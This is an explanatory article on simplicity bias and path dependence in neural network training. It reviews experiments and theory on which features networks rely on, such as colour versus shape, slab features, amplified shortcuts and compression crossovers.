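# Simplicity Bias and Early-Training Path Dependence in Neural Networks

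## What do the two views claim, and where do their predictions differ?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on simple features or functions when more complex ones fit the data equally well. A feature is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, that a network can compute and use to predict the label. Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the details and order of its training, beyond the dataset as a whole. Many datasets contain several features that would each be enough to predict the label. One view is that simplicity determines which of them the network ends up using, and that the order of events during training makes no difference. The other view is that what the network learns first influences the final network.

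### Why training data leave several solutions open

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a random number generator sets their starting values (random initialization), which are determined by a single number called the seed. Training then repeats one step many times. The network predicts labels for a small random batch of examples, a loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and each weight moves slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whereas plain gradient descent uses the full dataset at every step. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so early steps could affect the outcome of training. Because the weights move in response to error, they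 should change little once the error is gone.

The training labels rarely determine a unique solution. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) starts from an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Common image networks can fit its 50,000 training pictures perfectly even with random labels, and this takes about as long as fitting the true labels. A network with that much capacity can fit the true labels in many ways, some of which fail badly on new pictures.

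In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a small network learns to tell stars from moons in images where the object's position also predicts the category. The network does well on similar images, but a different test set shows that it classifies by position rather than shape. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended feature. Position is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

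The general name for this situation is underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by how many models fit the data under the standard training procedure but give different predictions on data from a broader distribution. Ordinary test scores cannot reveal these differences because the test images come from the same source as the training images.

### A running case with colour and shape

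Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built image sets that show which feature a network uses. The running example here is a simplified version of their design. Each image shows one object. In the training set, red objects are always squares with label 1, green objects are always ellipses with label 2, and blue objects are always triangles with label 3. A network can score 100% on this set using either colour or shape alone. We can find out which it uses by testing it on a mismatched image, such as a red triangle. If the trained network outputs 1, it used colour, and if it outputs 3, it used shape.

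Let X_ij be an image with colour i and shape j. The training set holds only the matched images X_ii, with label i. The colour rule assigns label i to every X_ij and the shape rule assigns label j, so the rules agree on every training image and disagree on every mismatched one. Over all nine combinations, a network that follows the colour rule perfectly scores 100% when the correct label is the colour and 33.3% when it is the shape, because only three of the nine are matched.

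In the experiments, the object's size and orientation also predicted the label. Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different architectures on the matched images, each from ten random starts. All three relied far more on colour than on the other features, although the convolutional network ResNet20 also learned the others to some extent. The ranking barely changed between starts.

Colour is the simpler feature here in the sense that a network can identify a colour category from a single pixel, whereas shape requires it to relate many pixels to each other, as *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out. Scimeca and colleagues measured the gap by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorize each labelling. Colour took about 1,200 parameters and shape about 17,600.

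Networks do not always rely on colour. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested an Inception network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by comparing a probe image with two others, one matching it in shape and one in colour. The network's internal features put the probe closer to the shape match in 68% of trials on one image set and 97% on another. But ImageNet's labels name kinds of object, which colour alone would seldom identify, so colour was presumably a weaker predictor than shape in that network's training, whereas the features in the running case predict equally well.

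### Three hypotheses that are easy to merge

The result that networks use colour is compatible with more than one story about why. People who write about simplicity bias often run together three hypotheses:

- (a) Simple features win whatever the order in which the network learns things.
- (b) Simple features win because networks usually learn them first.
- (c) Chance or early data decide which feature the network learns first, and that choice lasts.

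Scimeca and colleagues explain their own result along the lines of (a). Far more settings of the weights implement a simple function than a complex one, they argue, so a search through weight space is much more likely to end at a colour solution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an order-free account of a different kind. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. If p is a candidate model, the cost to minimize is

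L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that one pays for using p in place of the true distribution. Suppose colour predicts the label a little less well than shape. The shape model then becomes the cheaper one once N exceeds (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape). If describing shape costs 1,000 bits more and saves a tenth of a bit per label, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. In the running case both features predict perfectly, the second term is zero for both, and colour wins at any N.

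Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, varying how predictive and how complex the competing features were. They report that trained networks switched features along the same trajectory as the ideal compressor. N is the size of the dataset, not the length of training. The formula does not include the order of the examples, so it is a clean statement of (a), but a network could follow it under ordinary training and still depart from it when someone deliberately changes the order.

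*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) presents an early form of hypothesis (b). Its networks needed by far the most epochs to learn a set of symbols, and fewer than 100 epochs to learn any of the simpler cues. When a symbol and a simpler cue both predicted the label, the networks relied on the simpler cue. The paper proposes that the two cues give equally good minima of the loss, and that training settles in whichever takes fewer iterations to reach. Gradient starvation is a mechanism for why the slower feature never catches up: learning on it slows because the other feature already fits the labels and leaves little error to correct.

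There are several reasons to expect networks to learn colour first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examines a set of coloured digits in which 90% of each class share a colour. It finds that colour accounts for more of the variation between images than digit identity does, and that networks come to rely on colour early in training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear classifiers to the internal activity of networks and found that colour could be decoded more accurately than shape even before training. They then trained networks on images where colour and shape each determined the label. Afterwards, colour could be decoded almost perfectly, while in some layers of one architecture shape was harder to decode than before training.

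All of this fits (b), and nearly all of it fits (a). The feature with the shortest description is usually also the one a network learns fastest, so ordinary training runs won't distinguish the two views. That requires experiments designed so that the simplest feature is not the one learned fastest.

One way to test the two views is to change the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that, in simplified linear networks, gradient descent from small starting weights learns the components of the data one by one, strongest first, taking time proportional to 1/s for a component of strength s. Spectral descent, the idea behind the recent optimizer Muon, learns all the components at once and loses this form of simplicity bias. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) adds that noise from small batches restores the one-by-one order. If simplicity bias appears with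 sequential learning and disappears without it, that favours (b). This evidence isn't decisive, because a defender of (a) can reply that each optimizer has its own fixed bias toward certain solutions, and the derivations cover only linear networks.

Hypothesis (c) drops the assumption that the simple feature reliably comes first. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides some support. It trained sets of models that did equally well on ordinary test data and found that their behaviour on stress tests varied with arbitrary choices such as the seed. The version of (c) in which chance determines the outcome looks weak for colour against shape, because the ten random starts differed so little. It is more plausible where two features are about equally easy to learn. Agreement between seeds is not evidence against the version in which early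 data determine the outcome, because those runs all used the same kind of data throughout.

Both (b) and (c) assume that a feature learned early persists, but they disagree about why it is learned early. Under (b), the reason is a stable property of the feature, while under (c) it is something that could easily have turned out differently.

### What path dependence covers

In 2022, AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger proposed a definition of path dependence that has shaped much of the later discussion. They called a model path-dependent to the extent that its behaviour is sensitive to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They wanted to know whether early checks and interventions could shape the goals of advanced AI systems, but the definition applies to any network.

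They divided path dependence into eight aspects, four of which matter most here. The first is variation between seeds, which is how much the final models differ when the same architecture is trained several times on the same data. The second is sensitivity to early interventions, such as adding a few special training examples near the start and never showing them again. The third is whether early circuits survive. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one piece of the computation, and early circuits may persist to the end of training or be replaced by later, more efficient ones. The fourth is how the result of training can be predicted. If some fixed measure of the candidate solutions, such as the size of the circuit each one needs, is enough to predict which one training will produce, there is no need to follow training step by step. Path dependence is high if the only way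 to predict the result is to work out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns next given that, and so on.

Hebbar and Hubinger guessed that the strands are correlated, but said they had no proof. Hypothesis (b) suggests one way the guess could be wrong. If networks rely on colour because they learn it faster, runs with different seeds will give the same result, which looks like low path dependence. But an intervention that makes shape faster to learn will permanently change the outcome, which looks like high path dependence. Under hypothesis (a), path dependence is low on all four strands, and under the chance version of (c), it is high on all four.

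They stayed mostly agnostic about which world we are in. A commenter objected that there may be no single answer, because some training processes could be strongly path-dependent and others hardly at all. Hubinger agreed. That seems right, so a claim about path dependence should name the training recipe it refers to.

A prediction should also name the property being compared. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, describes a direct test on three small tasks, including handwritten digit recognition. The researchers trained networks to solve each task in two ways, through steady learning, in which training and test loss improve together, and through grokking, in which the network generalizes only after a long period of overtraining. Going by the title, the two routes produced the same features in different encodings. Two networks can use the same property of the input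 but compute it differently.

Averaging over seeds can also hide structured differences between training runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across several seeds implicitly treat the differences between seeds as noise to average over. They note that near the threshold at which an ability emerges, random variation sorts runs into clusters of generalization behaviour, and that these clusters correspond to different basins (regions of weight space with low loss). An average over such clusters may not describe any of the networks in them.

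### Typical outcomes and reachable outcomes

Commenters on the 2022 proposal also disagreed about what agreement between seeds can prove. One was willing to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another disagreed, arguing that replication was the wrong evidence and citing a toy network in which a penalty applied only at the start of training had a lasting effect.

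Suppose that all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same end state. Every replication anyone could run would then reach that state. But selecting the exception takes only about 50 bits, since 2^50 is roughly 10^15. An experimenter can supply that much selection with a simple, deliberate change to the first steps of training, because the starts are then no longer drawn at random. The first commenter accepted all this but would not call it path dependence if the path makes no difference across the starts that training actually draws from.

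The typical outcome and the reachable outcomes are two different things to measure. The typical outcome is where training ends up from ordinary random starts under a given recipe. The reachable outcomes are all the places training can end up if someone intervenes, including places that training almost never reaches from random starts. Agreement between seeds is evidence only about the typical outcome.

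Liu and colleagues measured both how much test accuracy varies between random starts and how much it changes with a prepared start. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD from random starts, and over five seeds the test accuracy was 84.8%, varying by about 0.2 points. These runs agree so closely that they give no evidence of path dependence. Then they first trained the network to fit random labels, switched to the true labels, and continued until it again fitted every training example. Test accuracy fell to 56.0%, a result that none of the random starts had come near but that was easy to reach from the prepared start. This preparation was extreme, however, since the network had to memorize the random labels completely. The gap also disappeared when training combined data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), momentum and a penalty on large weights, with both kinds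 of start reaching 95.3%.

Scimeca and colleagues ran a similar test on shape and colour, the features in the running case. They first trained networks to classify by shape, using both matched and mismatched images with shape as the correct answer. Then they randomly shifted the weights and trained the networks again on the matched images alone. After small shifts, the networks still relied largely on shape, but as the shifts grew, they switched to colour. Networks that started out relying on colour continued to do so even after large shifts. Training on matched images therefore typically leads to a colour solution, but it can lead to a shape solution from a smaller region of weight space.

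The network in that experiment may have kept using shape only because training had almost stopped changing its weights. It already got every matched image right, so it had almost no error left. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) points out that at a perfect fit, both the gradient and the batch noise of ordinary SGD vanish, so the weights stay where they are.

### Five tests

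The easiest test is to repeat training with new seeds. Both (a) and (b) predict that the network will rely on colour in nearly every run, so agreement between runs counts against the chance version of (c) but doesn't distinguish (a) from (b).

The change to the early data can be as small as including a few mismatched images, labelled by shape, in only the first batches. Under (a), these images have no lasting effect. Under (b), they matter only if there are enough of them to make the network learn shape before colour, whereas under (c), a small number might change the outcome.

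To reverse the learning order, an experimenter could show all the objects in grey until the network has mastered shape, and then train it on the original coloured images. This test best separates (a) from (b). The network should switch to colour if it favours the simpler feature whatever the order, but keep relying on shape if colour normally wins only because it is learned first.

Longer training and stronger regularization need separate rows in the table because, although both might give simplicity more opportunity to act, they can give opposite results. (Regularization is any addition to training, such as weight decay, that favours some solutions over others regardless of how well they fit.) In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the random starting weights in a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Under SGD with a low learning rate,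 test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between scales, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels. Extending the training to 5,000 epochs left the gap essentially unchanged, but a larger learning rate together with a penalty on large weights cut it to 0.3 points. The experiment did not directly test colour or shape, but it shows that an effect of initialization can last for thousands of epochs under one training recipe and nearly disappear under another. If a penalty makes a network drop an early feature that it kept through extra epochs, then early learning does have a lasting influence, but how much depends on the training recipe.

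The predictions below are for each hypothesis in its pure form, in the running case, where colour and shape both predict every training label.

| Test | (a) Simple features win whatever the order | (b) Simple features win because networks learn them first | (c) Chance or early data pick the first feature, and the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Colour in every run | Colour in nearly every run | Some runs use colour and others shape, unless the early data favour one |
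| Altered early data | Colour, with no lasting effect | Colour, unless the change makes the network learn shape first | A small change can turn the run to shape for good |
| Reversed learning order | Colour displaces shape | Shape stays | Shape stays |
| Longer training | Any run that still uses shape moves to colour | No change | No change, and runs that differ go on differing |
| Stronger regularization | Any run that still uses shape moves to colour sooner | No change, unless the penalty alters which feature the network learns first | Runs that differ go on differing |

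## Do networks rely on the simplest feature that fits?

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that such a network might misclassify a hairless cat because its wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in their 2020 review of shortcut learning, the source of the stars and moons in the last section.

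The texture result alone does not show that networks favour simple features. Hermann and Lampinen note that nobody knows or controls how ImageNet's features relate to its labels, so texture may just have predicted the labels better. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters need datasets in which they control how complex each feature is and how well it predicts the label.

### Slabs and collages

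In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such datasets from features that are each a single number. A linear feature is between 0.1 and 1 for every positive example and between −1 and −0.1 for every negative example, so one threshold separates the classes. In a slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate along the number line in several separate regions. For instance, a three-slab feature might have the negative examples around zero and the positive ones on either side. They ranked features by the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, a five-slab feature needs four and a seven-slab feature needs six.

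Their main synthetic dataset gives each example one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A random rotation then mixes the features, so no input number corresponds to a single feature.

Shah and colleagues test which features a trained network uses by randomizing one group of features at a time. They replace the group's values in each test example with values drawn from other examples, and leave everything else, including the label, unchanged. The network's performance falls to chance if it relies on that group alone, and stays the same if it ignores the group. They measure performance by AUC, a score for how well the network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

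In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, randomizing the linear feature lowered AUC to 0.5. Randomizing all the slab features left AUC at 1.0 and the spread of the raw scores behind the predictions essentially unchanged. The most lopsided test used 249 complex features, one simple one and a network with 2,000 hidden units. AUC stayed at 1.0 after randomizing all 249 complex features, but fell to 0.5 after randomizing the simple one.

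When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Too little data or too small a network therefore cannot explain why networks ignore the slabs when the linear feature is present.

They also made an image version, in which each input is a collage of a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, classified the collages by the digit alone, and randomizing the photographs had no effect on their scores. The collages are weaker evidence than the slabs because the photograph was a slightly worse predictor in practice as well as a more complex one. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, whereas the digits allowed 100%.

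Chance seems to explain little of these results. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks into ensembles, and the ensembles still ignored every complex feature. This is evidence against the chance version of hypothesis (c), at least where one feature is much simpler than the others.

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature the worse predictor. They drew 10% of the linear feature's values from a narrow band around zero regardless of the label, which limits that feature to 95% accuracy, and combined it with seven-slab features that predict the label perfectly. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on test data, although the same networks reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone. On the training data, they scored 98.4% to 99.9%, which is higher than the linear feature allows, so they had presumably memorized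 many of the ambiguous training examples instead of learning the slabs.

### Proofs for networks with one hidden layer

A hidden layer is a layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many pure-noise features. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the test error is close to zero and the weights on the linear feature are large, but the weights on the slab feature are about as small as they were at the start. The theorem therefore describes the early phase of training. It fits hypothesis (b), because the network solves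 the task before it learns anything about the harder slab feature.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general theorem about the end of training. It assumes an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose starting weights are scaled so that the hidden units learn from the data instead of staying close to where they began (the "rich" regime). Training follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and must converge. The features must be independent of each other once the label is known. Exactly one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, but the others also contain enough information to classify perfectly.

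Under these conditions the network ends up with only two kinds of hidden unit, and both respond only to the linear feature, however many other features there are. The proof builds on an earlier result by Chizat and Bach that such a network converges to the classifier with the largest margin. For weights of a fixed total size, this classifier makes the lowest score in favour of a correct label as high as possible. The end point therefore solves an optimization problem that doesn't depend on the order of learning, which is consistent with hypothesis (a).

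The theorem assumes that the linear feature separates the classes by a gap of at least 2, while in every other feature some positive and negative values lie no more than 1 apart. The simple feature therefore also has the widest gap, and the theorem doesn't cover data in which a complex feature has a wider one.

Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real photographs. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small one-hidden-layer network on its 2,048 outputs. On a task with two classes of photograph, a single direction in that 2,048-dimensional space nearly determined the prediction. Accuracy was 93.1% on the original data, 89.9% when they replaced everything except that direction with values from another image, and 49.5% when they replaced only that direction. A new network trained without the direction also classified well, so the remaining 2,047 dimensions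 contained useful information that the first network had hardly used. Replacing those dimensions still changed the first network's raw scores by about 29%, so it depended on them more than the slab networks had depended on their other features.

### Predictivity and availability

So far, "simple" has meant a decision boundary with few pieces. Hermann and colleagues showed that networks also favour some features over others that are equally simple by this measure. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

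Their synthetic data have two features, a core feature that matches the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that is no more predictive. A single threshold on either feature gives the best accuracy that feature allows. The experimenters embed both features in a 100-number input and make the shortcut more available by amplifying it, or multiplying its part of the input by a constant. Amplification changes neither a feature's predictivity nor the shape of its decision boundary. They can also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so that the trained network has to undo the scrambling.

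An optimal classifier would itself make some use of the shortcut, because the two features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

where reliance is the degree to which decisions over a grid of 900 test points follow the shortcut instead of the core feature. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. In one series of experiments, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, and the bias grew as the networks got deeper. Networks with ReLU or another common nonlinear activation function were more biased than networks with a linear one.

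A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the trade-off in a simple form. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero before amplification, so that a larger μ means higher predictivity. In a ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

whereas in a linear network, amplification creates no difference in sensitivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. The weaker feature should therefore have the greater influence once its amplification is more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the stronger one. The formula gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. The difference between the features shows up only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the derivation replaces the ReLU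 network's exact mathematics with an approximation.

Covering a larger area can amplify a feature in an image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used each shape's colour as a feature. ResNet18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, and when the size difference was large enough, it did so even if that colour was less predictive. Both features are colours, so this preference can't be due to colour being simpler than another kind of feature. In the running example, colour fills the whole object, so it is more available as well as simpler.

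They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs in which land birds and water birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. When the bird matched the label 99% of the time, ResNet18 was much more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

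Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when researchers measure it in a trained network instead of setting it themselves. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased, so high measured availability may partly reflect how useful the feature was during training. When there were several shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect one that the network learned later than another.

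The claim that networks rely on the simplest feature describes the slab experiments well, but these results show that among equally simple features, networks favour the one that is more prominent in the input. Hypothesis (a) can explain this only if amplification counts as part of simplicity. Hypothesis (b) explains it more directly, because the gradient on a weight grows with the size of the input it multiplies, so a network should learn an amplified feature faster.

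### What happens with a different activation function?

If gradient descent itself makes networks favour simple features, changing the activation function should make little difference. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* using collages of digits and photographs. The collages are like those of Shah and colleagues, but the task is harder because it uses all ten classes from each collection. In training, both the digit and the photograph predict the label. Two test sets measure how well the network does when only the digit or only the photograph is informative.

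The baseline was a small ReLU network with 32 hidden units. It relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy on the photograph test was no better than chance (10%).

They then searched for better activation functions with two nested loops. The inner loop trained a newly initialized network on the ambiguous collages with a fixed activation function. The outer loop adjusted the function, described by about 50 points joined by straight lines, to raise accuracy on a validation set. Only the digit was informative in the validation set for one search, and only the photograph was in the set for another. New networks trained on the same ambiguous collages relied more on the digit with the function from the first search, and more on the photograph with the function from the second.

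Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from the fit between the architecture and the data, and isn't an unavoidable effect of SGD. Their search for an activation function relied on validation images that showed which feature was wanted. The method shows that networks can favour the complex feature, but someone with only the ambiguous collages could not have used it to find the right activation function.

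The effect also weakened as training continued. Even with the function tuned for photographs, the network was less accurate on the photograph test than one trained on photographs alone, and networks trained for long enough ended up relying mainly on the simple features, so the reported results depend on stopping early. In the last section's table of predictions, (a) predicts this drift toward the simple feature, but (b) does not. The drift would be strong evidence for (a) if the networks had already fitted all the training labels when it began. Otherwise, the remaining training error could have caused it.

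Outside shortcut learning, the same method gave mixed results. On four standard image classification sets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and the search often found a function very close to one already in wide use. The learned activation functions did better when the network had to output the class as a number on a scale, with accuracy rising from 53.1% to 57.2% on one set of clothing images. On tasks of this kind, the better networks computed more complex functions, as measured by how much their output varied along straight lines between training examples. The strength of simplicity bias therefore depends on the activation function, which engineers have chosen largely by trial and error on image classification.

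### How much data makes the complex feature worth it?

None of these experiments varied the number of training examples, the central quantity in Marty and colleagues' compression account. In that account, the complex model gives a shorter total description of model and data once the number of examples passes a crossover, N*. This crossover equals the extra bits needed to describe the complex model divided by the bits it saves per example.

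For example, the noisy linear feature of Shah and colleagues determines the label in 90% of cases, so encoding the label in those cases takes no bits. In the other 10%, the feature is uninformative, and encoding the two-way label takes one bit. A model that uses only this feature therefore needs 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 excess bits per example, while a model that uses a perfect slab feature needs none. If the slab model takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the two models break even at N* = 2,000 / 0.1 = 20,000 examples.

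The example also suggests how the networks of Shah and colleagues could keep using the noisy feature without contradicting the theory. Suppose a network needs N₀ examples to learn the slabs when they are the only useful feature. Until then it predicts the label at chance, with a loss of about one bit per example, so the slab model's complexity is up to roughly N₀ bits by Marty and colleagues' measure (explained below). The crossover could then be as late as N₀ / 0.1, or ten times N₀. A training set large enough to teach the slabs alone could therefore still be much too small to make a network stop using the 95% feature.

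Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in networks trained on only 256 examples. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the difficult one required combining inputs nonlinearly. The networks relied more on the easy feature even though it matched the label 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. Encoding the labels with the difficult feature instead of the easy one would save about 0.25 bits per label, or about 65 bits over the training set. The compression account predicts the same preference if the difficult feature takes at least 65 more bits to describe.

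Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one setting, the digit's colour indicated the correct label 75% of the time. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. When colour was less reliable, they switched at a smaller training set size, as the formula predicts.

In another setting, the digit's shape predicted the label correctly in only 85% of images, and the relationship between colour and label was reversed between two equally common groups of images. A small pattern at the edge of each image identified its group, so the pattern and colour together determined the label exactly. To use this shortcut, a network had to memorize up to 200 patterns, half of them for each group. At intermediate dataset sizes, simplicity bias kept networks from using this complex shortcut, and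 they relied on shape instead. With more data they switched to the shortcut, and the switch took more data when there were more patterns to memorize.

For each setting, Marty and colleagues compared the predicted crossover with the dataset size at which the trained networks' main feature actually changed. The two had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value. However, the networks switched gradually, while the idealized learner drops one feature completely when it takes up the next. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, and each candidate model in the theory used only one type of feature, although using a mixture often works better on real tasks.

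Marty and colleagues estimated the number of bits in a model by training networks on versions of the data in which only one feature was informative, using larger and larger training sets. They then added up the extra loss on new examples that the networks incurred before they had learned the feature. By this measure, a model is simple if networks learn it from few examples, so the successful predictions are less surprising and are poor evidence for (a) over (b). The formula does not include the order of learning, but its measure of simplicity also measures how easily networks learn, and the experiments never reversed the usual order.

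### Are the losing features absent or just unused?

The randomization test shows which features affect a network's output, but the network could still compute the others in its hidden layers. This matters for path dependence because a network that already computes shape can switch from colour to shape by changing only how it uses its hidden layers, whereas one that doesn't has to learn shape from scratch.

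Hermann and Lampinen's decoders, linear classifiers fitted to hidden layers, help to tell the two cases apart. Networks trained on one feature partly suppressed the others, which could be decoded less accurately than before training but still above chance. Even a feature that helped predict the target could be suppressed. When colour was the target and shape was correlated with it, or the other way round, the correlated feature was generally no easier to decode than in an untrained network until the two features matched about 90% of the time.

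The experiment with the easy and the difficult feature gave a different result. Decoders could read the easy feature even when it was useless for the task, but they could read the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. More powerful nonlinear decoders did little better. The network still carried the individual inputs, since decoders could recover a single one with about 80% accuracy, but it lacked the combination of inputs that makes up the difficult feature. A losing feature that depends on such a combination may well be absent, whereas one like colour, which is already easy to read in an untrained network, tends to survive.

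Texture-biased networks seem to represent shape but not use it. Hermann and Lampinen cite Hermann and Kornblith, who found that shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network. If the network still classifies by texture, the bias must arise in the later layers.

Morwani and colleagues' results suggest that the answer can depend on the scale of the starting weights. In the rich regime, the network's hidden layer came to respond to only a few directions in its input, so it passed on little of the unused information. In the "lazy" regime, where weights hardly move from their starting values, the hidden layer kept responding to many directions throughout training, but the output still depended on only a few. The two kinds of network behave similarly on the randomization test, but one would probably be much easier to retrain than the other.

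Retraining only the last layer is a practical way to test whether a network has learned a feature. The experimenter freezes the rest of the network and fits a new final layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The new layer can only recombine what the frozen layers already compute, so if accuracy recovers, those layers already computed the right feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued that this retraining is enough to make networks robust to misleading correlations. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues introduced a version that needs fewer annotations.

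Even if a test of this kind succeeds, the network may not have learned the losing feature from the ambiguous data. Networks are often pretrained on a large and varied dataset, as the frozen ResNet-50 in Morwani and colleagues' experiments was, and may have learned the feature then. The method is also unlikely to recover a feature like Hermann and Lampinen's difficult one, which even nonlinear decoders couldn't find.

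Chance also affects how networks represent difficult features more than it affects which feature they use. Hermann and Lampinen compared pairs of networks trained on the same task from different initializations. They measured how similar each network's representations of the same images were to one another, then correlated these similarities between the two networks. The correlation averaged 0.62 for networks trained to recognize shape, but only 0.41 for those trained on texture, the hardest of the three visual features they tested. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. Networks that use the same feature can therefore encode it quite differently, and the differences are larger for harder features.

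## Why do simple features win?

The two main explanations for simplicity bias correspond to hypotheses (a) and (b). The explanation behind (a) is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. According to the explanation behind (b), gradient descent learns some features faster than others, and once it has learned the fast ones, little error remains to drive learning of the slow ones.

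### How often do random weights produce each function?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, began with untrained networks. They drew the weights at random many times and recorded which function the network computed each time. A function f here is a complete list of outputs, one for each possible input, so many different weight settings can give the same f. Let P(f) be the share of random draws that give f. They argue that

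P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. In theory, K is the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the list of outputs. No general method can compute that length, so in practice K is an estimate based on how well a compression algorithm (Lempel-Ziv) can shorten the list. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have, and 20 extra bits lower it to about a millionth.

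A rough argument explains the exponent. If fixing k bits of the weights is enough to make the network compute f, whatever values the remaining bits take, then about one in 2^k weight settings computes f. A function with a short description needs fewer fixed bits, so more settings compute it.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, and it holds only if the rule that turns weights into functions is simple and many weight settings give the same function. It is only an upper limit, so it rules out common complex functions, but a simple function could still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues state that the theory proves only that any bias will follow this form, so they had to measure whether networks are biased.

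One experiment used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The experiment sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and ranked the resulting functions by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(89r), which implies that the most common function appears in about 1% of samples. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The result hardly changed with the distribution of the random weights, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. In a convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the more probable labellings were again the simpler ones.

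The simplest way to bring in training is to discard every function that gets a training label wrong and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If S is the training set and P(S) is the combined probability of all functions that fit it, then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

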